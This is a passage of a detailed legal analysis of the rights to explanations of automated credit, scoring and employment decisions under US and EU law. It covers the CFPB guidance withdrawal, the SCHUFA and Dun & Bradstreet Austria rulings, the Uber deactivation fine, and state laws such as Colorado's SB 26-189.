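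On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The CFPB gave three reasons in its official notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It now wanted to issue guidance only when it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. It was cutting back its enforcement, so it had less need for guidance. And companies had no strong claim to rely on documents that were not binding. The CFPB did not object specifically to either circular in the notice, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

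The act, Regulation B and the commentary remained in place. The circulars had never imposed legal requirements of their own, and much of their content repeated the regulation, including the rule against ticking the closest box. Even the conclusion about opaque models follows from the text, since a lender that doesn't know which factors led to a refusal can't accurately describe them. The losses are the footnote on checking approximations and the examples about professions and shopping. A lender that writes "purchasing history" today can argue that no rule in force describes that reason as too vague, although an applicant could cite Fischl's case in response.

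Enforcement has probably changed more than the law. The CFPB announced that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require. Applicants can still sue, as Fischl did, and state attorneys general and the other federal agencies that supervise banks can still enforce the law. States can also add their own duties, as Colorado did with its 2026 law on automated decisions.

### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

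On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule amending Regulation B. It took effect on 21 July (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). The rule removed the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special lending programs for disadvantaged groups, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It did not change the section on adverse action notices, as confirmed in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule.

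Still, the end of the effects test makes an accurate notice less useful to some applicants. Under that test, a neutral-looking practice could be illegal if it fell more heavily on a protected group and the lender had no adequate business justification. Suppose a notice truthfully gives the default rate at the applicant's college as a reason for refusal. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that this factor had penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more than white ones. The applicant could previously have combined the notice with statistics on who was losing loans because of that factor. Now she would have to show that the lender intended to discriminate, for example by choosing the factor as a stand-in for race.

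The NCLC points out that claims about discriminatory effects remain possible under the Fair Housing Act for home loans and under some state laws. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule.

### Which explanation is the accurate one?

Shanklin and colleagues examined three common measures of faithfulness. All of them change the inputs and watch what happens to s, the score that supports the model's decision:

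infidelity = average of (claimed change in s − actual change in s)²

sufficiency = s(full record) − s(named factors only)

comprehensiveness = s(full record) − s(record without the named factors)

Infidelity measures how wrong an explanation is about the effect of changing inputs. Sufficiency measures how much support the decision loses when only the named factors are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much it loses when they are removed. A good explanation therefore has low infidelity, low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

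Shanklin and colleagues then built a small model with four factors and a score of 20. Replacing one factor at a time with a baseline value lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The researchers compared three explanations that each give every factor a number. The two leading factors are a different pair in each explanation.

| Two leading factors | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
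| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation ranks first on each measure. The explanation led by factors 1 and 2 does best on infidelity, because its numbers exactly match the effects of changing one factor at a time. But those two factors alone support a score of only 1, whereas factors 2 and 3 support a score of 7. Removing factors 3 and 4 lowers the score most, because only factors 1 and 2 remain. The model is artificial, so the example proves that such reversals can happen but not that they are common in lending. A better calculation would not reconcile the measures, because they test different claims. Someone therefore has to decide what "principal reason" means in a notice.

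Shanklin and colleagues studied how far the law decides this by examining a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for writing adverse action notices. The procedure groups related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that an applicant could understand. It then compares the refused applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, and uses a version of SHAP to divide the difference in score among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

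Shanklin and colleagues find that the law gives real guidance on which reference profile to use. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, so it should compare her with someone who met the standard, preferably only just. One of the commentary's two methods makes this comparison, which suits the aim of showing applicants where they fell short. The bank's researchers allowed for such a profile, but their illustration used a much stronger one, at the favorable 75th percentile on every input. Lenders could still comply without following this guidance, however, because the commentary also accepts a comparison with all applicants.

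The law is unclear about which reasons a lender must give when factors work together. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and high card use add 4 units of risk, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 units and recent inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The bank's procedure splits the joint effect, assigning 2 units each to history and card use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting the card use alone would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the credit bureau had misreported her card use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

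Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone fails in a different case. If a lender applies a single penalty when an applicant has either or both of two problems, an applicant with both would still get the full penalty after fixing one. Neither factor would appear to matter, although together they caused the whole penalty.

A plain points table avoids this difficulty because each factor adds its points regardless of the others. A factor's share of the difference is therefore exactly the number of points the applicant would gain by matching the reference profile on that factor. Many executors instead apply rules, such as refusing anyone who has both a short credit history and high card use. If the notice doesn't have room for both facts, the operator still has to decide which to include.

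## What must European lenders and credit bureaus explain?

A US lender that refuses credit must give reasons, whether a loan officer or a scoring system made the decision. Under the GDPR, the right to an explanation depends on how the company decided. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

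Article 15(1)(h) adds the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, along with their significance and likely consequences. To use this right, a refused applicant has to ask, and her refusal has to fall under Article 22. The second condition is hard to apply in lending because a credit bureau usually calculates the score and another company, such as a bank or phone company, decides what to do with it.

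### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice dealt with this division of labor in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21). A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had assessed her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's state data protection authority thought SCHUFA had answered adequately and declined to act, according to IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce.

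In December 2023 the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The Court wanted to close a gap that would exist if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its logic to the woman. The lender might have to, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the judgment, the company that calculates the score has to explain the calculation. IHK Saarland reports that the woman could therefore demand meaningful information about the logic from SCHUFA.

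### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) concerned how much a credit bureau must tell a person it has assessed. A mobile phone operator refused to give or extend a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK, because the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain the logic. The bureau had already given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the bureau because CK could not understand from what it had told her how it had arrived at her score.

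An invented example shows how little equal weighting explains. Suppose a bureau considers age, address and length of residence, converts each into a value from 0 to 100 and takes the average:

score = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃) / 3

One applicant has the values 90, 80 and 10, and another has 10, 80 and 90. Both score 60, and the bureau could truthfully tell both that it weighted the factors equally. But the first applicant would not learn that her length of residence had lowered her score, nor the second that her age had.

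CK had won her case, but the bureau told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so on the ground that the bureau had already done enough. CK challenged that refusal in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the bureau had to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data that the bureau had used to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
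- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK had received on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

CK could have used these to redo the calculation. The expert also wanted the bureau to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the bureau had told the truth.

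The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check. The score that the bureau had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but the assessment used to refuse her the contract treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. "Equal weighting" therefore did not seem to describe the calculation that led to the refusal.

### The procedure "actually applied"

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in CK's case that a bureau must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data to obtain the result. If the Vienna court confirmed that the bureau had produced two conflicting results, the bureau would have to explain the difference and how it had obtained the result that led to the refusal. The EU standard therefore requires a faithful explanation, as US credit law does.

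The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. A bureau cannot comply merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail. It also cannot claim that its process is too complicated to explain, an excuse the CFPB also rejected in its withdrawn circular on algorithms. The person must be able to understand which of her data the bureau used. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

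A complicated model is hard to explain both briefly and faithfully, because any short description leaves most of it out. Counterfactuals are short, but a bureau can often choose among many, and the Court did not indicate which to give. A short points table is much easier to explain both briefly and faithfully, because the whole procedure may fit on a page.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It objected only to giving a formula as the whole answer, so a bureau could presumably still supply the formula alongside a plain explanation, and some applicants would want it.

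The Vienna court had also asked whether CK was entitled to enough information to verify the explanation herself. The Court of Justice did not give her a general right to do so. It pointed out that the opening words of Article 15(1) give her access to her personal data, so she can check its accuracy. She could find a wrong address this way even if the bureau explained its logic poorly, but she could not tell from her data whether the bureau used the logic it described.

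An authority or court may have to check that for the applicant. If a bureau believes that its explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, because each case must be decided individually.

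### Who is entitled to the explanation?

Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) responded within two weeks with a circular to the financial services industry that described the new standard as high. It said that a general description of a scoring method would probably not be enough, and that the answer had to address the person's own case. It also warned that it could fine even companies that did not realize they were breaking the GDPR but should have.

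It has since found that both a credit bureau and a company that used the bureau's score breached the GDPR, in a decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025). It ruled that the bureau had violated a person's rights under Article 22 by automatically calculating and passing on a score called the RiskIndicator, and had failed to tell the person about the automated decision-making or its logic. The company had breached Article 15(1)(h).

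Several courts have focused on whether there was a decision to explain at all. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, overturned a ruling in favor of a consumer who wanted a credit bureau to explain a score. A mail-order company had looked up the score in April 2019, and a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal to let a customer pay by invoice or in installments. The lower court held that this possibility was enough. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof required a finding that a company had made a particular decision about this consumer, that the score had played a decisive part in that decision, and that the decision had seriously affected the consumer.

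German courts have disagreed about how much an applicant must prove. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court judgment, presumes that if a company pays for a bureau's services, the score strongly influenced the company's decision, unless someone shows otherwise. Two higher courts were stricter a few months later. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) holds that an abstract risk that a score had some influence is not enough. OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) likewise denies an injunction to a person who cannot point to a decision that rested largely on the score.

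Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a case about SCHUFA's duties under Article 15(1)(h) on 18 June 2026. ad-hocnews (2026) reported that the judges were inclined to overturn a Dresden ruling that had given consumers broad rights to information. Their preliminary view was that calculating a score is not necessarily automated decision-making. The court scheduled its ruling for 21 October 2026.

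Under the stricter approach, an applicant may need the lender to explain its decision before she can demand that the bureau explain her score. This is because the lender knows how much the score counted, and she usually doesn't. The Bayreuth presumption would spare her this, and it seems fairer to put the burden on the companies that have the records.

### The Digital Omnibus

As of early December 2026, the text of Articles 15 and 22 had not changed. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Commission wanted Article 22 to list the conditions under which companies may automate decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to automated decisions.

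Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, appear to have removed that change from their first compromise draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A later draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), describes Article 22 as a right in its preamble, but it also makes clear that a company may fully automate a decision about a contract even if a human could have made it. The same draft would let companies refuse or charge for an access request if they can prove that the person making it has an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to demand compensation.

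The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin once it adopts its own position, which Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expected in February. The Parliament's draft report from June largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that a Parliament committee had proposed (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

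### A lower threshold for consumer credit

Borrowers have had another way to get an explanation since 20 November 2026, when the rules of Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225 began to apply. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. It applies even if the lender automated only part of the decision, and the applicant does not have to prove that a score determined it. Article 86 of the AI Act also does not require full automation.

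Under the directive, the applicant can ask the lender for human intervention. This entitles her to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give her own point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the loan decision. The lender must tell her about these rights.

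The table compares the two laws in typical situations.

| Situation | GDPR right to the logic | Consumer credit directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone refuses an online loan application | Yes, from the lender | Yes, from the lender |
| A bureau's score largely determines the refusal of a loan | Yes, at least from the bureau | Yes, from the lender |
| A loan officer sees a score but refuses the loan on other grounds | Probably not | Yes, from the lender |
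| A phone company refuses an ordinary contract because of a bureau's score | Yes, at least from the bureau | No |
| Someone checks her own score, and no company has acted on it | No, under the Austrian ruling of June 2026 | No |

The directive adds most in the loan officer's case. A lender can avoid the GDPR's duty to explain its logic by having an employee genuinely make the decision, but the directive still requires the lender to explain the automated part.

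The directive binds lenders but not credit bureaus. A lender that buys only a credit score can explain how much the score counted in its decision, but it needs the bureau's cooperation to explain the score itself. The directive excludes home mortgages and ordinary phone contracts, so it would not have helped CK.

EU countries implement directives through their own laws. Germany's implementing act added a provision on scoring, § 37a, to the Federal Data Protection Act, effective November 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organizations (vzbv), calls § 37a the country's first comprehensive legal basis for scoring. The provision sets requirements for transparency and data use, while people still enforce their individual rights under the GDPR.

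### A score that people can add up

SCHUFA, which had once withheld its factors and weights as trade secrets, introduced a much simpler score in March 2026. It cut about 250 data points to twelve criteria. Each criterion earns a number of points, and the total runs from 100 to 999:

score = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₂

SCHUFA calls its credit score the world's first to be completely transparent. It says people can easily add up the points themselves and, for the first time, see the same score as the companies that assess them. If so, nobody should be shown a good score while companies use a bad one, as happened to CK.

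SCHUFA's new score is a transparent executor in everyday use in Germany, where SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people. It doesn't use a language model to read documents first. The formal record consists of entries in SCHUFA's files, such as the age of a person's oldest credit card or how long she has lived at her address.

The table also makes exact counterfactuals easy to calculate. Suppose someone gets 40 points for one year at her address and would get 70 for five. Four more years there would raise her score by exactly 30 points if nothing else changed. The Court of Justice thought this kind of explanation might be enough for CK.

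Even an exact explanation of the score does not explain the lender's decision. The extra 30 points would help her only if they lifted her above the lender's minimum, which is not in SCHUFA's table. SCHUFA notes that banks combine the score with other data. The vzbv report lists as an open question how people can learn how a score affects their chances of getting a loan or phone contract.

### What people complained about

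The vzbv report draws on cases that people brought to consumer advice centers between March and May 2026. It can show what some people still found unclear or objectionable after SCHUFA published the arithmetic, but not how common these problems are, because the centers wrote up the cases that struck them most.

Many complaints concerned the switch from the old score to the new one. People whose finances had not changed dropped from "excellent" or "very good" to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient". One said their score rose under the old system, then fell sharply under the new one a day later. A man with no debts and more than €300,000 in cash felt harmed by a score of 695. The points table shows how he got 695, but not why the old system rated someone higher, because it calculated scores differently. CK was entitled to an explanation of why two results about her differed. A person whose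 rating fell in the switch might claim the same right if a lender had refused them because of the new score.

Some people had trouble with the explanation itself. One man could not see which factors had lowered his score or how to improve it. Others wrote to SCHUFA and received only general information or no answer. A public scoring method helps only people who can find their own points. SCHUFA has an online tool that explains the score, but users must first register and prove their identity, and some of those who complained may never have used it.

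In another complaint, a consumer wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA would do so only if he supplied an official certificate of registration, which he would have to pay for, and he could not find out where the existing entry came from. If the entry was wrong, the table added up his points correctly but from a false fact. The table's transparency probably helped him notice the entry, since the age of an address is one of its criteria, but did not help him get it corrected.

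Some people objected to the criteria themselves. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one person asked. Others resented losing points for switching to a cheaper bank account or electricity supplier, or for companies' credit inquiries, which they could not control. A 22-year-old objected that SCHUFA was treating the normal circumstances of his age as risks. These people knew, or believed they knew, which facts had cost them points. They wanted to know why those facts should count, which the arithmetic of the score cannot show. To justify the criteria, SCHUFA would need evidence, such as default rates for people who move often, and probably also an argument that it is fair to judge someone by what similar people have done.

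That is a limit of the table, but the complaints also show why it is useful. People could object to SCHUFA counting the age of their oldest credit card because SCHUFA had disclosed that it did. The woman in the 2023 case could not have objected in this way because SCHUFA had withheld the factors from her.

Knowing the published criteria gives people only limited ways to protect or improve their scores. They can stop switching suppliers, as people told the advice centers they felt pressured to do, but they then pay more for electricity. A 22-year-old can only wait for a credit card to get older. In its report, vzbv asks lawmakers to keep criteria unrelated to payment from unfairly disadvantaging people, and to create hardship procedures that consider individual circumstances.

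## What must employers and work platforms explain?

The GDPR rights that CK used against a credit bureau also apply at work. A bank usually decides on an application once, but ride-hailing software assigns trips and sets fares all day, and occasionally determines whether a driver can keep working. Drivers for Uber and Ola demanded to know how the companies' software made these decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted most of their requests in three linked judgments on 4 April 2023.

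### The Uber and Ola judgments

WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes a case in which British drivers asked how Uber matched them with passengers, set fares in advance and calculated their average ratings. Another group had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud and, according to WageIndicator, had no personal contact with the company. Ola's drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the app distributed trips.

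The court accepted that software made decisions about rides, fares, ratings, suspected fraud and account closures, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights including by unfair automated decisions*. This extended the right to an explanation well beyond dismissals. Decisions about rides matter because the distribution of trips determines what a driver earns, even though each trip is worth little.

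Uber argued that the decisions were not fully automated because employees had checked the software's findings before the accounts were closed. The lower court agreed, but the appeal court found that these checks were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. If the appeal court had accepted such checks, a company could have avoided the duty to explain by having someone approve each decision without examining it.

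Under EU guidelines, a real check requires reviewers to have the power and expertise to overturn the software's result and to look at the data behind it in each case, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026). An employee's review of a two-stage system might fail this test if she read only the formal record. If the record lists three unnecessary detours by a driver, she can confirm that three exceeds the limit, but she can't tell whether a closed road made the detours necessary.

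The court ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors it had considered and how much weight each had at an aggregate level, so that they could reasonably challenge its decisions, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. ADCU is the drivers' union that supported the case.

Like the "equal weighting" in CK's case, aggregate weights don't explain an individual decision, and they can even mislead. In an invented example, a platform rates a driver from 0 to 100 on three kinds of suspicious behavior and calculates

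fraud score = 0.5 × detours + 0.3 × cancellations + 0.2 × complaints

A driver needs his own ratings, as well as the weights, to know which part of his score to dispute. If his ratings are 10 for detours, 90 for cancellations and 20 for complaints, they add 5, 27 and 4 points to his score, so he should dispute the cancellations. If he knew only the weights, he would assume that he had lost his account because of detours. The court ordered Ola to disclose some information of this kind, including its internal profiles of drivers and the performance tags attached to them. Two years later, in CK's case, the Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data, which makes it harder for a company to disclose only general weights.

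Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the companies could not withhold relevant information by calling it a trade secret. They had two months to comply. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied for two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom, and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

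### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for similar automated decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the legal grounds were Article 22, on fully automated decisions, and Article 13, on what a company must tell people when it collects their data. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

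France's data protection authority, CNIL, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the software looked for drivers who made unnecessary detours to raise the fare, or who accepted trips they did not intend to complete. Uber told Sterling that it had never automated a permanent removal. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

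It is less clear what information was missing. The Board's summary refers to inadequate information about automated decision-making, which suggests that drivers lacked a general account of the system. But according to a spokesman for the authority cited in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations* (Newman, 2026), Uber had not told drivers enough about the reasons for the deactivations for them to properly understand or challenge the decisions. That sounds more like a failure to give individual reasons. Kaamel, a compliance company, noted soon after the announcement that the authority had not published the full decision, which would show what Uber's messages to drivers contained.

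Explanations that are faithful by construction would have solved only part of Uber's problem. Suppose a platform uses a program that removes every driver whose average rating stays below 4.6, and it tells a driver that his was 4.5. He receives an accurate and complete account of the rule under which he lost his job. The platform would still have breached Article 22 if nobody had reviewed the decision and none of the exceptions applied.

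### What the Dutch authority expects

Four months before it announced the fine, the authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions. Under the draft, a company must make a general explanation available in advance and give a specific one to a person who asks for her data or contests a decision. The specific explanation must cover the personal data used as factors, the essential elements of the algorithm (such as weights and intermediate steps), and the connection between the data and the result, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). In a two-stage system, the formal record is an intermediate step, so a company that followed the draft would probably have to disclose it.

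The draft also calls for plain and definite language. It cites a 2024 ruling by the Amsterdam district court that words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" are too unclear for an explanation.

The authority ranks models by how easily a company can explain them. Small decision trees and systems with a limited number of rules are the easiest. SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals can help with some harder models, but the draft cites research that found no such method complete enough for a person to check the decision. The authority knows of no adequate technique for the most opaque models, and a company must establish whether it can explain such a model's results at all before using it.

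Asking a language model to explain itself does not count as an explanation. The draft gives the example of a model that answers "3" when asked for the square root of 9, then says that 3 times 3 is 9. This justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the model arrived at it. The same objection would apply to a translator that justified its own reading of a document. A two-stage system belongs at both ends of the authority's scale, because a short list of rules is easy to explain but the language model that supplies the facts is not.

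Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) discusses the draft in the context of fully automated decisions under Article 22. The Dutch DPA planned to publish the final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

In recruitment, an employer often sees more than the candidate does. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes online assessments that give the employer more detailed results than the candidate. It considers this hard to reconcile with the right to an explanation, since a candidate can hardly dispute results she hasn't seen.

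### The Platform Work Directive

Article 11 of the EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who work through platforms a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, so it does not matter whether the decision was fully automated. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise and well-supported written reply. These rights also cover the self-employed.

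Under Article 10, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. When the program in a two-stage system makes a decision, its calculation is the reason for that decision. When a manager has to decide, the calculation is only a recommendation, and she may follow it for other reasons, such as an earlier complaint about the driver. If she does, a letter that reproduces the calculation would describe the program accurately but would not faithfully explain her decision. US credit law likewise requires the loan officer's own reasons when an officer turns down an applicant who passed the scoring stage.

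EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) described that work as still under way in late August. A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a country has implemented it, so drivers in a country that is late still have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Most people don't work through a platform, and their employers usually have a manager make the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers many of these cases. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used to recruit, promote, dismiss or monitor workers. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations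 of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

She doesn't have to show that the AI system decided alone. But "main elements" could mean less than the full procedure that the Court of Justice expected a credit bureau to explain. An employer might try to satisfy Article 86 by writing that software compared her experience with the job description and a manager then chose candidates with more experience. This would describe the software's role and the main ground for the decision, but it wouldn't tell her that the software had missed two of her jobs.

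Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere, and EU or national law can make exceptions to it. It may therefore add little for a driver who gets written reasons under the Platform Work Directive, or for an applicant who can use the GDPR because software alone rejected her. It adds most for someone whose employer relied on an AI system but left the actual decision to a person.

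The AI Act also covers less technology than the GDPR. *EU AI Act and GDPR* (Cooper, 2025) points out that automated processing can be as simple as a set of fixed rules, and that not all of it is AI. An employer that used a points table to score form data might fall outside Article 86, but this would be much harder to argue if the employer added a language model to read CVs.

The date when Article 86 starts to apply is open to argument. The postponement to December 2027 covers the technical requirements for high-risk systems. Article 86 is not one of them, which suggests that it kept the act's original date of 2 August 2026. But the article depends on the act's definition of a high-risk system, so an employer could argue that it has no practical effect until the rules on those systems apply. A cautious employer would be ready to answer requests for explanations now.

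### Colorado's law on automated decisions

US employers generally don't have to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. Colorado will come closer to requiring this when SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, signed on 14 May 2026, replaces a broader AI law from 2024 and covers employment, lending, housing, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. If an automated tool materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organization must send that person a notice within 30 days that explains the decision and describes the tool's role in plain language, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

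The state attorney general must adopt rules on the content of these notices by 1 January 2027, and the strength of the duty to explain the tool's role will depend largely on how specific the rules are. For example, under weak rules, a company might write only that software ranked the applicant below the candidates who got interviews. That would describe the tool's role, but it would be useless as a statement of the principal reasons for a credit decision. A lender can meet the Colorado requirement by adding information about the tool to its federal adverse action notice, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law firm's blog.

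The applicant can ask for the personal data behind the decision and have factual errors corrected, but she has no right to have opinions, predictions or scores corrected. A translator's output could be hard to classify. If it misreads the dates on a CV and records two years of experience instead of twelve, that is a factual error, but the employer can call an entry such as "limited leadership experience" an opinion.

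She can also ask for a human review where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overturn the decision, and understand the main factors behind the tool's output, and may not simply defer to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) adds that the reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available. This is the most useful part of the law for someone harmed by a mistranslation, because the reviewer has to go back to her CV. The Law Monitor's contributors, who advise lenders, call the review requirement unworkable and fear that it will undermine fair lending. Reviewers with discretion can indeed treat similar applicants differently, but a reviewer who corrects a misread date applies the same standard to everyone.

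The law's definition excludes some simple tools, including spreadsheets without machine learning and tools that only summarize or organize information for human review. A company with a two-stage system might argue that its translator only summarizes documents and its executor is just a spreadsheet. This argument is weak if the system uses the summary directly to make a decision, because nobody reviews the information and coverage depends on whether the technology's output affects the outcome. The argument is more plausible if a recruiter reads the summaries and makes the choice, although a mistake in a summary could hurt an applicant just as much.

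Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement. Enforcement may also start late. The AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the case continued. The court's order also covers the replacement law, and it bars action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

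### California and New York City

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A job applicant or employee can ask how the technology processed her data and how the business used the result. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They therefore don't cover a recruiter who understands a tool's output, considers other information and has the authority to decide differently, though Colorado's law can.

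New York City regulates hiring tools mainly through audits. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

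If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A rejected woman can learn that the tool selects women less often than men, which no individual explanation would show her, but she does not learn why it rejected her.

| | Colorado | California | New York City |
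|---|---|---|---|
| Can she learn how the tool affected her own case? | Yes, within 30 days and without asking | Yes, if she asks | No |
| Does the law cover a tool that only advises a recruiter? | Yes, if it materially influences the decision | No, if the recruiter is genuinely involved | Only if the recruiter relies on it heavily |
| Does she learn how the tool treats different groups? | No | No | Yes, from the published audit |

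### Are hiring scores consumer reports?

Some applicants are trying to get more from a much older law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In January 2026 two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants for large employers. They argue that its scores are consumer reports under the Act, like the background checks that employers buy from outside companies. Eightfold denies collecting data in the way they allege. The CFPB took a view similar to the plaintiffs' in a 2024 circular that covered algorithmic hiring scores, but withdrew it in May 2025 together with its circulars on credit.

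If the plaintiffs are right, an employer would have to give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it, and she could dispute mistakes with the company that produced it. In a two-stage hiring system, the report might well include the formal record. If the software had recorded two years of experience instead of twelve, she could then see the mistake while the employer could still change its mind. The act would not help her if the employer ran the same software itself on the CV she had sent, because it regulates reports from outside companies.

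## What reasons must public bodies give for automated decisions?

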